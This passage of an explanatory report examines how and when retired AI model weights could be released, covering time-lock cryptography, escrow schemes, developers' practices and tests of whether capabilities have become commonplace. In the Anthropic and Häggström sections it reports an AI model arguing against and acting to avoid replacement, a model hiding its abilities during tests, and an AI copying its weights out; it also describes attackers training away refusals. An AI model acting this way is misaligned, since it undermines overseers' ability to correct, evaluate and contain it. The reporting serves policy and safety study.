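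But these licences delay permission to use code that people already have. MariaDB's *Trust and legal* describes the source code as always publicly available. A criminal who had a model's weights could ignore the licence, so a developer that wanted a closure period for safety would have to withhold the weights. It could use a licence to set the terms of a later release, but would need some other way to guarantee that the release happened.

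### A lock made of arithmetic

Cryptographers have tried to enforce a delay without relying on anyone's good behaviour. In *Time-lock puzzles and timed-release Crypto* (1996), Rivest, Shamir and Wagner wanted to encrypt a message so that nobody, including the sender, could read it before a set time. An ordinary code with a short key gives an unreliable delay, because a thousand computers can test a thousand keys at once. They needed a calculation in which each step depends on the previous result, so extra computers would hardly help.

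They used repeated squaring. It works like this with small numbers:

1. The maker picks two secret prime numbers, 3 and 59, multiplies them and publishes the result, 177.
2. The maker also publishes a starting number, 2, and a number of steps, seven. At each step the solver squares the current number, divides by 177 and keeps the remainder. The results are 4, 16, 79, 46, 169, 64 and 25. (The third is 79 because 16 squared is 256, which is 79 more than 177.)
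3. The maker reaches 25 by a shortcut. Squaring 2 seven times gives 2¹²⁸. Subtracting one from each prime and multiplying gives 2 × 58 = 116, and a theorem of Euler's allows the maker to subtract 116 from the exponent without changing the remainder. That leaves 2¹², or 4,096, and dividing 4,096 by 177 leaves 25.
4. The maker adds 25 to the key that decrypts the message, say 100, publishes the total, 125, and destroys the primes. Anyone else must do the seven squarings to find 25, subtract it from 125 and recover the key.

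Anybody can factor 177 into 3 and 59 and then use the same shortcut. Real puzzles therefore use primes hundreds of digits long, which nobody knows how to recover from their product in a reasonable time. The maker can set a puzzle that takes the solver trillions of squarings while doing only a few thousand multiplications. Anyone who found a fast way to factor such numbers could open the puzzle early.

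### The 35-year puzzle

In April 1999 Rivest set a puzzle, LCS35, to mark 35 years of MIT's Laboratory for Computer Science. It was meant to take another 35 years to solve, and the solution would open a time capsule. Rivest later explained in *Comments and observations about timelocks and verifiable delay functions* that he had estimated a computer of the time could do 3,000 squarings a second. He assumed that speeds would rise by 22% a year until 2012 and 7.5% a year after that, so he required about 80 trillion squarings, which would have taken more than 800 years at the 1999 speed.

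Bernard Fabrot, a self-taught Belgian programmer, solved Rivest's LCS35 time-lock puzzle on 15 April 2019, about 15 years early. He found the puzzle in 2015 and ran the calculation on one core of his home computer, using a faster software library than Rivest's original program. *LCS35 Time-Lock Crypto Puzzle* (Rivest, 2019) gives his computing time as three years and three months, while MIT CSAIL's *Programmers solve MIT’s 20-year-old cryptographic puzzle* gives three and a half years. A team led by Simon Peffers, a former Intel engineer, finished on 10 May after two months, using a new squaring algorithm on a programmable chip. These times imply roughly 780,000 squarings a second for Fabrot and 15 million for Peffers's team.

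Neither solver found a way to avoid the squarings, but Rivest had underestimated how much faster computers would do each one. The capsule stayed shut for twenty years, although the calculation that opened it took little more than three, because the computing time only starts to count when somebody begins work on the puzzle. Wired's *A Programmer Solved a 20-Year-Old, Forgotten Crypto Puzzle* (2019) adds that MIT had merged the laboratory into a larger one, whose director hadn't known the puzzle existed until Fabrot wrote to her.

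Rivest's replacement puzzle requires 2⁵⁶ squarings, about 900 times as many as the original, and uses a longer number, according to ScienceBlogs' *ron rivest publishes new time lock puzzle* (2019). It should last until at least 2034, according to MIT CSAIL's *Time-Lock Crypto Puzzle, and Time Capsule of Innovations*.

For AI weights, an error of this size could be serious. A developer that aimed for ten years might find its model open after five, or still closed after fifteen because nobody had paid for the calculation. The people with the best hardware would also open the lock first. Peffers's team was almost twenty times as fast as Fabrot, and a government or criminal group with a similar advantage could use the weights for years before anyone else knew the lock had opened. Rivest and colleagues thought puzzles might be best suited to delays of less than a month.

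### Keys published on a schedule

If precise timing is essential, Rivest and colleagues recommend trusted agents instead. In one version, an agent creates a pair of keys for each future date. It publishes the locking key immediately and the unlocking key when the date arrives. Anyone can lock a file until, say, 1 January 2036 without showing it to the agent or telling the agent that it exists. An agent could store a key for every day of the next fifty years in about 3.6 megabytes.

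A single agent might cheat or disappear, so the user can split the file's key into shares, lock each share with a different agent's key, and choose how many shares are needed to recover the file's key. If five out of seven are needed, five dishonest agents could open the file early, and three that vanished or refused to publish could keep it closed for good. If only three are needed, three dishonest agents could open it early, but it would take five missing or unwilling agents to keep it closed.

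If researchers discover in 2035 that the locked model is far better at designing pathogens than anyone had realised, an agent can't hold back the key for that file alone, because the same key opens everything locked until the same date. In another version of the scheme, each newly published secret also reveals all the earlier ones, so the agent would have to stop publishing permanently to keep the model locked.

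Outsiders also cannot check what is in the file before it opens. Rivest and colleagues acknowledge that it could contain junk. A developer could publish a locked file, and the public might discover only years later that the weights inside were incomplete.

### Commitment against correction

The table assumes that the company has already signed the contract, published the code or distributed the locked file.

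| Arrangement | Who can block release? | Who can hasten it? | Can new evidence of danger stop it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escrow or a right like KDE's | The third party, by not acting; the owner, by avoiding the condition or going to court | The owner | Only if the contract allows for it |
| CLOCKSS | The board; a publisher that puts the material back online | The owner of the rights, by consenting | The release clause does not list danger as a reason to refuse |
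| Business Source License | Nobody, for a version already published | The company | No, and people already have the code |
| Time-lock puzzle | Nobody, but somebody has to do the calculation | Anyone with faster hardware or a better method; a maker who kept the primes | No |
| Scheduled keys | Enough agents acting together | Enough agents acting together; the owner, if it kept a copy | Only if agents also withhold the key from everyone else who used that date |

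A company that can halt a release because a model is dangerous can also halt it for commercial reasons and claim the model is dangerous. Removing that power solves the problem of trust, but then the company can't correct a mistake in its original commitment. Since nobody can recall published weights, a time-lock puzzle or an unconditional schedule seems a bad choice for any model whose risks are still uncertain.

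An older idea would leave more room for judgement. Rivest and colleagues attribute it to Timothy May, who first discussed the problem. In May's scheme, agents would store shares of the secret itself and agree to release them on a set date. For AI weights, an archive could hold an encrypted copy while five independent people each held a share of its key, with any four able to open it. Two of them could delay the release by withholding their shares if new evidence appeared, without affecting any other file. A thief who broke into the archive would get nothing usable, and the developer could not cancel the release by deleting its own copy.

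Two overcautious keyholders could also keep the weights closed forever, so the contract would need to limit the reasons for refusing and make each refusal expire. The keyholders should test the deposit while the model is still in service by decrypting it under supervision and comparing the decrypted model's answers with those of the public version.

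## What have AI developers done with the weights of older models?

Leading AI developers have mostly kept the weights of retired models closed. Anthropic has promised to preserve its weights but has not promised to publish them. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has talked of releasing old models as museum pieces "someday". Elon Musk's company xAI published the weights of Grok 2 in August 2025, then missed the date it had set for releasing Grok 3's. The companies could drop any of these plans, because none has announced a contract or an outside keyholder that would require it to follow through.

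### GPT-2's four releases

In 2019 OpenAI released the language model GPT-2 in planned steps. This is the best-known example of a developer releasing weights gradually, although the model was new and did not come from an archive. GPT-2 could write several paragraphs of fairly coherent English, and OpenAI feared that people would use it to produce fake news, impersonate others online and automate spam. OpenAI had trained four versions with different numbers of weights and released the smallest first.

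| Month in 2019 | Weights in the version released | OpenAI's reasons |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | Researchers could study a weaker version while OpenAI assessed the danger of the others |
| May | 355 million | OpenAI had considered how easily each size produced coherent text and how soon others would build something similar |
| August | 774 million | Outside researchers had begun to study misuse, and other groups were building comparable models |
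| November | 1.5 billion | OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse and wanted to complete a full test of staged release |

From May, OpenAI also shared the larger versions with selected researchers before releasing them publicly. A group at Cornell asked people to rate the credibility of the model's writing. The largest version scored 6.91 out of 10 and the next largest 6.72, so on this measure the last release added little.

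OpenAI had less control over the timing than the table suggests. Within days of the August release, two recent Brown University graduates published their own model, which was the same size as the full GPT-2. The lack of strong evidence of misuse is only mildly reassuring, since spammers have no reason to reveal which model wrote their messages. But the delay gave researchers nine months to study weaker versions before OpenAI published the strongest.

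### OpenAI's museum pieces

OpenAI did not publish the weights of another language model until 2025, though its executives discussed the idea several times. In an October 2022 email, Altman told the board that he wanted to release a model about as capable as GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, that could run on ordinary computers. He thought this would discourage others from releasing similar models and make it harder for new projects to get funding. The email became public in a lawsuit between Musk and Altman, and Willison (2026) quotes it.

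The Decoder's *OpenAI's open source days for GPT models are over for now* reports that Altman gave a safety reason for waiting at an event in Munich in 2023. He argued that open models lag behind the most advanced ones, and that developers can use the interval to make the technology safer. He expected very good open models "a few years later", once people understood the limits. His argument resembles the case for a closure period, but he was talking about open models in general and did not promise to open any particular one.

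In early 2025 Sam Altman said in a Reddit question session that OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" about openness, according to eWeek's *Sam Altman Says OpenAI Has Been on “The Wrong Side of History” Regarding Open Source*. Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's chief product officer, added that the company was considering releasing more of its previous models. That spring OpenAI announced its first open language model since GPT-2, Fortune (2025) reported. But the two gpt-oss models it published in August were new.

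In October 2025, someone asked Altman whether OpenAI would ever open old models such as the original GPT-4. According to the transcript *Sam, Jakub, and Wojciech on the future of OpenAI with audience Q&A* (2025), he replied, "We might do those as museum artifacts someday," but called GPT-4 big and "not that good". He thought OpenAI could build a tiny model that did more and was more useful to people.

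He is probably right about most users, but a historian who wants to know how GPT-4 behaved in 2023 needs GPT-4 itself, not a better model. His answer also weakens the safety argument for keeping GPT-4 closed. If a tiny model that anyone can download would be more capable, publishing GPT-4 would presumably add little to what an attacker could already do.

A company may have other reasons to keep an old model closed. vale.rocks' *AI Model History is Being Lost*, an essay on a personal website, suggests that competitors might learn techniques from old weights that newer models still use. Some models also reproduce copyrighted text or give dangerous instructions, and the company may not want anyone to keep testing them. The essay's explanations are plausible, but they are guesses.

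OpenAI removed the first version of GPT-4 from its API on 26 March 2026. Four months later the company had not released the model for historical or any other purposes, according to Daily News' *Will Frontier AI Labs Ever Release Weights of Deprecated Proprietary Models?*, a summary of a Reddit discussion. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, the company normally gives at least six months' notice before shutting down a generally available model, and some customers may be able to arrange dedicated computing capacity to keep using it afterwards. OpenAI must therefore keep at least some weights past the shutdown date, but the notice period does not commit it to preserving them.

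Outsiders can't tell whether a closed model still exists. In *AI Brown and AI Koditex* (2025), researchers collecting samples of text from important models regretted missing the original GPT-3, which they called "probably lost forever", though OpenAI may well have a copy. In response, they collected text from closed models while they could and relied on published weights for the open ones.

### xAI's missed date

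xAI has gone further than OpenAI or Anthropic in opening older models. It published Grok 1 in 2024 and Grok 2 in August 2025. The second release, described on xAI's *Grok 2* page, consists of 42 files totalling about 500 gigabytes. According to The Decoder's *xAI has released Grok 2 as an open model*, the licence allows free use for research and non-commercial projects but forbids using Grok 2 to train other large models.

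When Musk announced the release of Grok 2's weights, he said that Grok 3's would follow in about six months, or around February 2026. Grok 3 would then have been about a year old, having come out in February 2025. Outlook Business' *Elon Musk's xAI Open-Sources Grok 2.5* reported that some safety experts urged caution, partly because Grok had recently produced hateful output. Musk's timetable gave only a date and did not depend on any test of what the model could do.

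On 8 February 2026 someone asked Musk on X, the social network he owns, whether xAI would open Grok 3, and he replied "Yes". This only repeated his pledge, but TechBriefly's *Elon Musk confirms xAI will open source Grok 3 model* (2026) described it as fulfilling the pledge. That summer, It's FOSS's *X (Formerly Twitter) is Possibly Going Open Source* noted that the six months had ended "with nothing to show for it".

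The same article called Musk's record on openness mixed, since he did provide a promised update to the code that ranks posts on X. He may still publish Grok 3, but he gave no public reason for the delay, so outsiders can't tell whether it reflects a safety concern, a commercial decision or neglect. By contrast, an American agency that wants to keep a record classified past its deadline must apply to the Appeals Panel at least a year in advance.

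### Anthropic's promise to preserve

On 4 November 2025, Anthropic committed to keeping the weights of its publicly released models and of any model it uses significantly for its own work from then on. When Anthropic retires a model, it also interviews the model about its development and use, and keeps the transcript with the weights.

Research is only one of Anthropic's reasons for keeping old models' weights. In fictional test scenarios, Claude Opus 4 argued against being replaced and sometimes misbehaved when it had no other way to avoid it. Anthropic hopes models will be less likely to react this way if retirement does not mean deletion. It also thinks, more speculatively, that models might have experiences or preferences that matter morally.

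Anthropic's promise to preserve model weights doesn't name anyone who would take them over if the company closed, and it provides no way for outsiders to check that the files are intact. It also doesn't mention the software needed to run the models or commit Anthropic to letting anyone use them.

In 2026, Anthropic kept Claude Opus 3 available after retiring it. According to *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, paying subscribers can use the model, and researchers and others can apply for API access, which the company intends to grant liberally. Anthropic chose Opus 3 because many users and researchers found its character unusually interesting. It also gave the model a newsletter, after Opus 3 asked in its retirement interview for somewhere to share its "musings and reflections".

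Anthropic did not commit to doing the same for other models, and it retired seven more between February and November 2026. Those dates apply only to the platforms Anthropic operates. Amazon and Google set their own schedules, so a model that Anthropic lists as retired may still be in use on their services.

A commenter on *Anthropic commits to model weight preservation*, a post on the forum LessWrong, doubted that keeping old models available would cost as much as Anthropic suggests. The commenter argued that most of the cost probably comes from answering millions of users, so running an old model once a month would take very little computing power. That seems right for occasional research sessions, provided the old software still works. The argument is less convincing for a service that must respond at any time, because the company must keep hardware ready even when nobody is using it.

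### What users and researchers want

GPT-4o drew the largest protest over a retired model. OpenAI removed it from ChatGPT in August 2025 and restored it after users objected. In October, Altman told users that OpenAI had "no plans to sunset 4o", though he would not promise to keep it forever. OpenAI retired it from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, with about two weeks' notice.

For *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, Wu (2026) collected 61,846 posts about the model from 6,270 accounts on X. Of the posts that gave a reason for keeping it, 37% mentioned trust, emotional support or a continuing relationship, and 31% mentioned its style or the quality of its answers. About 28% complained that there was no equivalent replacement. Many of these people might be satisfied if OpenAI kept the service running, and few could run such a model at home.

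Publishing the weights would also let people run GPT-4o without a safeguard OpenAI had been using, which switched some sensitive conversations to another model. Altman said that GPT-4o could make things worse for people in a fragile psychiatric state.

The dispute also showed that preserving a model means deciding which version to preserve, because OpenAI had updated GPT-4o repeatedly. In March 2025 OpenAI said it planned to bring the improvements in ChatGPT's version to a fixed, dated version for developers. According to Wu, it had not done so by August 2026, and the most recent fixed version was still from November 2024.

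Scientists also need old models to repeat their work. *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications* (2026) examined 8,931 mentions of AI models in biomedical papers. In 41.6% of them, the model's retirement date fell within two years of the paper's publication. A third of the 172 papers that cited Claude Sonnet 3.5 appeared after Anthropic had retired it, by which time nobody could repeat those experiments through Anthropic's API.

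*New methods for deprecating artificial intelligence systems will preserve history* (Johnson and Obradovich, 2024) accepts that developers have a reasonable interest in restricting access to outdated models, but calls on companies and policymakers to balance that interest against the value of preserving the technology and comparing versions. According to vale.rocks's summary of the proposals, developers could run old models on request at the user's expense and would not face penalties for providing access. A public body or other third party could also host the models.

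The essay on vale.rocks doubts that there is enough demand to pay for a third-party host, and warns that a company could refuse access to a journalist investigating it. Its author would prefer companies to publish the weights but sees little reason for them to agree. The objection about journalists is a good one, though an independent body could decide who gets access. Demand from scientists may also be higher than the essay assumes, since many papers depend on retired models.

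Some users have asked for the weights themselves. Before Google's planned retirement of Gemini 2.5 on 17 June 2026, a Dutch developer posted *Proposal: Model Escrow and Sunset Open-Weight Release for Gemini 2.5* on the company's forum. The developer wanted Google to publish the weights on the day of the shutdown, under a licence limited to research and preservation. Google would save the cost of running the models, and responsibility for safety would pass to whoever ran them. Google had not replied in the thread. (A later list by TrueFoundry, a software company, gave 16 October as the earliest shutdown date.)

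The proposed licence might shift some legal responsibility to users, but it wouldn't make the model less dangerous. Although retirement is a convenient time for the developer to publish the model, since the service is ending anyway, it is not evidence that publication has become safe.

### Could it be reckless to keep the weights?

In *On model weight preservation*, Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who writes about AI risk, thinks the arguments for Anthropic's commitment to preserve model weights together make a considerable case. He considers the value of old models to researchers fairly uncontroversial. But he rejects the idea of keeping weights so that models won't misbehave when threatened with replacement. He argues that if a company has to adopt a policy to avoid provoking its AI, it should never have deployed that AI.

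Häggström mainly objects that a developer may discover too late what a model can do. Tests before release are unreliable, partly because a capable model might hide its abilities, and people were still finding new abilities in GPT-4 months after its release. If Anthropic learned that a model already in service was extremely good at designing biological weapons, it would need to shut the model down quickly. If it then kept the weights, an outsider might steal them, or an AI system might copy them out of the company. Häggström concludes that Anthropic should break its promise in such a case, and that it shouldn't have made the promise if the case is at all likely.

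A reader replied that the company could move the weights to a maximum-security facility with no outside network connection. Safety researchers could study how the model became dangerous there, and the company could set a date for permanently deleting it.

Offline storage seems better than deletion as a first response, because deletion can't be undone and the weights might help researchers recognise the same danger in other models. Storing the weights offline would make remote theft much harder, but an employee could still carry out a copy, and researchers would need powerful computers inside the facility to run the model. For a sufficiently dangerous model, even a small chance of theft might outweigh anything researchers could learn. Anthropic could add an exception to its promise for such models, with someone outside the company confirming the danger so that Anthropic could not use the exception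 to destroy an embarrassing model.

The reader's deletion date would end the closure period by destroying the model, and it would be as hard to choose in advance as an opening date. If another developer published an equally dangerous model before then, deleting the stored copy would no longer protect anyone from that capability, but researchers would still lose the chance to study the deleted model.

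## How could one tell that a model's capabilities have become commonplace?

A dangerous capability is commonplace when repeated tests over some time have confirmed that people can get the same help from models they can already download, at a price a likely attacker could pay. Open-weight models now match a leading model's general test scores after about four months and its hacking scores after roughly four to seven months. Neither figure shows whether the leading model's ability to help with biological weapons has become commonplace. A developer would have to test that separately, and keep testing, because better tools and training can make an old model more capable.

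### Turning marginal risk into a test

Marginal risk is the expected harm if the developer publishes the weights minus the expected harm if it keeps them closed. Suppose a model would raise a group's chance of carrying out an attack from 1% to 3%. If the group has no other help, publishing the model adds two percentage points. If the group can already download another model that would raise the chance to 2.9%, publishing the same model adds only 0.1 percentage points.

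An assessment should compare the archived model's capabilities with help that nobody can withdraw. An open-weight model therefore counts in full, but a rival company's closed model counts for less because the company can monitor its customers and ban them.

A test for archived weights could be more exact than the American "widely known" criterion for nuclear data:

| Question | A usable answer | An answer that is too weak |
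|---|---|---|
| Which capability? | A named danger, such as breaking into computer networks, with named tests | General intelligence |
| Matched by which models? | Two open-weight models from different developers, tested with the same tools and further training | One closed rival |
| At what cost? | The full cost of doing the task, within the means of the attackers who matter | The download is free |
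| For how long? | The match has held through repeated tests for a set period | One good result |

Cost needs to be considered separately because many people who can download a large model can't afford to run it. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) estimated that running DeepSeek V3 on one's own machines required at least $256,000 of graphics processors, plus servers. Renting computers avoids that outlay, and Epoch AI, a research group, found that the price of a given level of performance fell more than tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025. A capability could therefore be commonplace for governments a year or two before it is for small criminal groups.

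### How far behind are open models?

In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models had trailed the best models by an average of 3.5 months since January 2023, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months. It combined many benchmarks into one index, then measured how long open models took to reach each score that a leading model had reached. The lag varied a lot. An open model took about 14 months to catch up with GPT-4, but for a while in 2024 the best open model was level with the best closed one.

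Models small enough for a home computer take longer to catch up with the best models. In August 2025 Epoch AI compared models on four benchmarks and found that a single gaming graphics card costing under $2,500 could run models as good as the best ones from 6 to 12 months earlier. It warned that developers are more likely to tune small models to particular benchmarks, so the lag in real use may be somewhat longer.

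Epoch AI repeated the general comparison for January to May 2026 and found an average lag of four months. It used a lenient method, resampling the benchmark results and counting an open model as having caught up if it beat the older closed model in at least 5% of the samples. When Epoch AI instead required the open model's best estimate to be higher than the closed model's, the lag rose to six months.

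A developer deciding whether to publish weights should be stricter still, and could require the open model to win in 95% of the samples. The developer would then not publish the weights if the result were uncertain, whereas under the lenient rule a noisier test makes it easier to declare a match.

The true lag may also be longer because open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, which developers can't practise on. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, put the lag at four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten on private ones. Leading companies also hold back some of their best models, so the comparison omits them.

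Government testers have measured hacking ability separately. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that GLM-5.2 matched closed models from four months earlier on short tasks and from almost seven months earlier on long simulated attacks. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), compares the model's overall ability to that of a closed model from December 2025, but its hacking ability to that of one from February 2026. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives the newest estimate, from October 2026, of a hacking lag of six to seven months.

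| Estimate | What it covers | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, August 2025 | Four benchmarks, models that run on one gaming card | 6–12 |
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General index | 3.5 |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General index | 4 (6 on a stricter test) |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Public benchmarks; private benchmarks | 4–6; 8–10 |
| CAISI, July 2026 | Overall ability; hacking | About 6; about 4 |
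| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | 4–7 |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking | 6–7 |

These estimates use different tests, so the two later hacking figures don't show that the lag has grown. AISI did find that the lag had shrunk from the six to ten months it measured through most of 2025. Because the results vary this much, a developer should name its tests in advance. Otherwise, it could later pick whichever test gave the result it wanted.

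Judged by general ability, Claude Opus 4 would have counted as commonplace long ago. Epoch AI scores it at 143 on its index. In July 2025, two months after Opus 4's launch and almost eleven months before Anthropic retired it, Alibaba published the weights of a model that scores 146. But the index doesn't measure the weapons-related skills that had worried Anthropic.

### OpenAI's worst-case study

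Before OpenAI published its gpt-oss models in August 2025, its researchers tried to find out how much harm an attacker could do with the larger one. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, point out that other developers had mostly reported how often their open models refuse unsafe requests. Attackers can remove those refusals, so refusal rates are a poor measure of the worst case.

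The researchers imagined an attacker with strong technical skills and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but without the means to build a model like gpt-oss from scratch. Their training brought gpt-oss's refusals close to zero without making it less capable. They also trained versions to do as well as possible in biology and hacking. They did not release any of these versions.

They then compared the results with those of OpenAI's closed model o3 and, in biology, with those of three Chinese open-weight models: DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

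| Tests | Compared with o3 | Compared with open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Biology, four tests run by OpenAI | One point better on one test, worse on the others | Usually the best, but clearly ahead on only one test |
| Biology, four tests run with the non-profit SecureBio | About level | About 3–5 points better than DeepSeek R1 |
| Hacking | Level or worse | No comparison |

Extra training helped noticeably in biology, partly because the model no longer refused, but it made little difference in hacking. In the simulated networks, no model completed an attack without hints.

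OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) gives the two questions the company asked before release. The first was whether an attacker could train the model to reach OpenAI's "High" threshold, which in biology means giving novices meaningful help to create known threats. The second was whether the release would significantly advance what open models could do in biology. OpenAI's internal safety advisers concluded that the model stayed below the threshold even after such training. On most of the biology tests, another open model already scored about as well as gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues say their results contributed to the decision to release the model.

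The first question sets a limit that applies whatever rivals have done, and the second is about marginal risk. Using both seems right. The comparison was also cautious in one respect, because the researchers gave the extra training only to gpt-oss. Rivals might have improved with it too, making the added risk smaller than it looked.

Most of the tests in OpenAI's study were harmless stand-ins for dangerous work, and some margins of error were several points wide. The researchers may also have missed methods that attackers would find later. OpenAI was judging its own product, although outside groups commented on the study.

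### A precedent in export control

American export controls include an older test of availability. Under the Export Administration Regulations, the Commerce Department can lift a national security control on a product after finding "foreign availability", which means that a comparable product is actually available from a non-American source in large enough quantities to make the control ineffective. The president can still keep the control on national security grounds while negotiating with the other suppliers' governments.

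Quantity matters for machine tools, because a foreign factory that makes ten a year can't supply every buyer. It hardly matters for AI models, because one set of published weights can supply everyone. A mistake is also harder to correct with AI models. If the foreign supplier of a machine tool closes, the government can restore the control and stop later shipments, but a developer can't take back weights it has published.

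For AI models, the difficult condition is comparable quality. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reported in June that GLM-5.2 had impressed Silicon Valley by matching Claude Opus 4.8 at working as an agent. The Trump administration was then still debating how Anthropic should release two stronger models. Two weeks later, CAISI published measurements showing that GLM-5.2 scored 21% and Opus 4.8 scored 38% on a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. Anyone who had declared the two models equivalent based on the first weekend's reactions would have been wrong about hacking, a large part of what worried the government.

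### A general score can hide a specific danger

A model can be ordinary in most ways and exceptional in one. In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 scored 91% on graduate-level science questions and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview scored 93%. On the test of working attacks, GLM-5.2 scored 21% and Mythos Preview scored 57%. Epoch AI put Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend in hacking.

Testing each danger separately is a remedy, but only for dangers that somebody has thought of. If nobody knows that an archived model is unusually good at something harmful, nobody will check whether open models are too. Such a capability is less likely to have gone unnoticed if many customers used the model for a year or more, though the developer's filters may have kept most of them from trying the most dangerous requests.

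### Old weights can become more capable

The weights in an archive don't change, but people find better ways to use them. Letting a model work for longer can help a lot. The Decoder describes a study by Lyptus Research in which GPT-5.3 Codex could complete hacking tasks that take a human about three hours. When it could work through five times as much text, it completed tasks that take a human more than ten hours.

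Further training can also make a model much more capable. According to noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026), Z.ai built GLM-5.3 on the same base model as GLM-5.2 and attributed every gain to additional training. Two months after GLM-5.2 came out, GLM-5.3 was so much better at hacking that Z.ai delayed publishing its weights.

In the gpt-oss study, extra training in hacking achieved little, perhaps because OpenAI had already trained the model extensively to work as an agent. An older model that never had agent training might improve more.

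Old closed models may also contain more knowledge than their scores reflect. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 took almost five times as much computing to train as GLM-4.7, an open model from December 2025 that scores far higher. Modern training methods might draw out abilities in GPT-4 that its developers did not in 2023. This is speculative, but Wallace and colleagues note that many harmful capabilities depend more on combining knowledge about the world than on reasoning.

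Most new methods that improve the archived model will also improve open models, so they don't necessarily widen the gap between them. In a fair test, the developer would give the archived model and the open models the same modern tools and further training, then compare the best results from each. The developer would have to repeat the test shortly before publishing the model, because a two-year-old result wouldn't reflect what people had learned since.

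### Each release lowers the bar for the next

Suppose the best open model scores 100 on some dangerous skill, and developers agree that releasing a new model adds little risk if it scores no more than three points higher. Ten releases later the best open model could score 130, although no single release made much difference. Wallace and colleagues warn about this and recommend considering absolute risk as well.

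Archived models can largely avoid the problem because their developers can wait. If the rule requires existing open models to score at least as high as the archived model on every named danger, with no allowance for small differences, publishing the archived model doesn't raise the best score among open models. A developer also shouldn't be able to count its own open models. Otherwise it could publish a new model slightly ahead of its rivals, then use that model to justify releasing an old one.

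Under this rule, the least cautious developer still determines the timing. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that Z.ai was holding back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safety controls. Once Z.ai published them, releasing any model that was worse at hacking added less risk than before, whether or not other developers thought two weeks was enough.

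### Common but still harmful

A capability can be widely available and still do serious damage. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks, at about $1,000 each, before users received the update. Faster updates would help, because the attacks depend on the delay between publishing a fix and delivering it. Withholding a weaker archived model would not stop these attacks, because attackers already have GLM-5.3.

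In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner argues that governments can't keep a fixed level of capability scarce for long, because it rapidly gets cheaper to reproduce even as the best models get more expensive to build. A rule restricting access to that level would therefore have to cover more and more people and machines.

Toner, an AI policy researcher, proposes treating the lag as an "adaptation buffer", a limited time in which society knows what is coming and can prepare. Companies that run power grids and water systems could improve their security. Governments could screen orders for synthetic DNA, stockpile protective equipment and invest in vaccines that work against many pathogens. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, similarly urge measures that reduce the harm a capability causes at a given level of spread.

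She still favours delaying open releases, because a delay lengthens the buffer. But she concedes that the buffer may be too short if AI advances very quickly, and that her argument doesn't cover the danger of AI systems escaping human control. The first concession matters more now than when she wrote, because AISI's four to seven months is very little time to replace a hospital's old computers.

One argument for openness, made in an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, is that extraordinary restrictions are extraordinarily costly. The essay notes that nuclear nonproliferation has been at least partly enforceable because weapons require enriched uranium, which is hard to get. Copying weights requires nothing comparable. The International Center for Law & Economics thinks that, as open models spread, making systems harder to attack matters more than trying to keep technology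 from adversaries. AISI worries about misuse but acknowledges that open models give users a base that no provider can change or withdraw.

In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, argues that open models help defenders because the systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. His company had used GLM-5.2 while defending itself during a breach. A critic named Papadatos replies in the same article that attackers adapt faster, since a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week and a hospital can't.

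Both may be right about new models. Their arguments are much weaker for an old model that open ones have already overtaken, because neither defenders nor attackers gain much from a less capable tool. The remaining benefit of publication is mostly historical and scientific, so it is reasonable to wait a year after a match to see whether the result holds. The wait would not give defenders more time to prepare for the open models, which are already out.

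### Larch, a hypothetical model

Suppose a developer worries that its closed model, Larch, could help people with hacking and with biological weapons. It will publish the weights only after two open-weight models from different companies have matched Larch's capability in each area, at a cost a small group could afford, and each match has held for 12 months. A failed retest restarts the 12 months.

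| Date | Event | Result |
|---|---|---|
| January 2027 | The developer launches Larch | The weights are closed |
| May 2027 | An open model matches Larch's general score | No effect |
| August 2027 | One open model matches it in hacking | No effect until a second one does |
| November 2027 | A second open model matches it in hacking | The hacking wait begins |
| February 2028 | The developer retires Larch | No effect |
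| June 2028 | Two open models match it in biology | The biology wait begins |
| November 2028 | A retest confirms the hacking match | Larch passes on hacking |
| March 2029 | A new training method improves Larch more than the open models in biology | The biology wait ends without a pass |
| September 2029 | Two newer open models match the improved Larch in biology | A new biology wait begins |
| September 2030 | Retests confirm both matches | Larch passes on both dangers |

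Larch passes 31 months after its retirement and 40 months after an open model matched its general score. Without the setback in March 2029, it would have passed that June. If the new training method had appeared in July 2029 instead, the weights might already have been public, and anyone could have used the method to make Larch better at biology than any other open model.

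## What could stay sensitive in old weights after their capabilities are common?

Old weights can contain personal data, copyrighted text, weaknesses that newer models share, and clues to a developer's methods. A training method may lose its commercial value within a year, but a private phone number can stay sensitive for as long as its owner lives. An archivist can black out the number in a paper file and release the rest, but nobody has a reliable way to remove it from a finished model. In the United States, a document that draws on several classified sources takes the longest classification period among them. A similar rule for models would keep almost all of them closed for a lifetime because of the personal data they contain. That would be excessive where open-weight models already expose the same data, but a developer would have to check whether they do.

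### How a model memorises text

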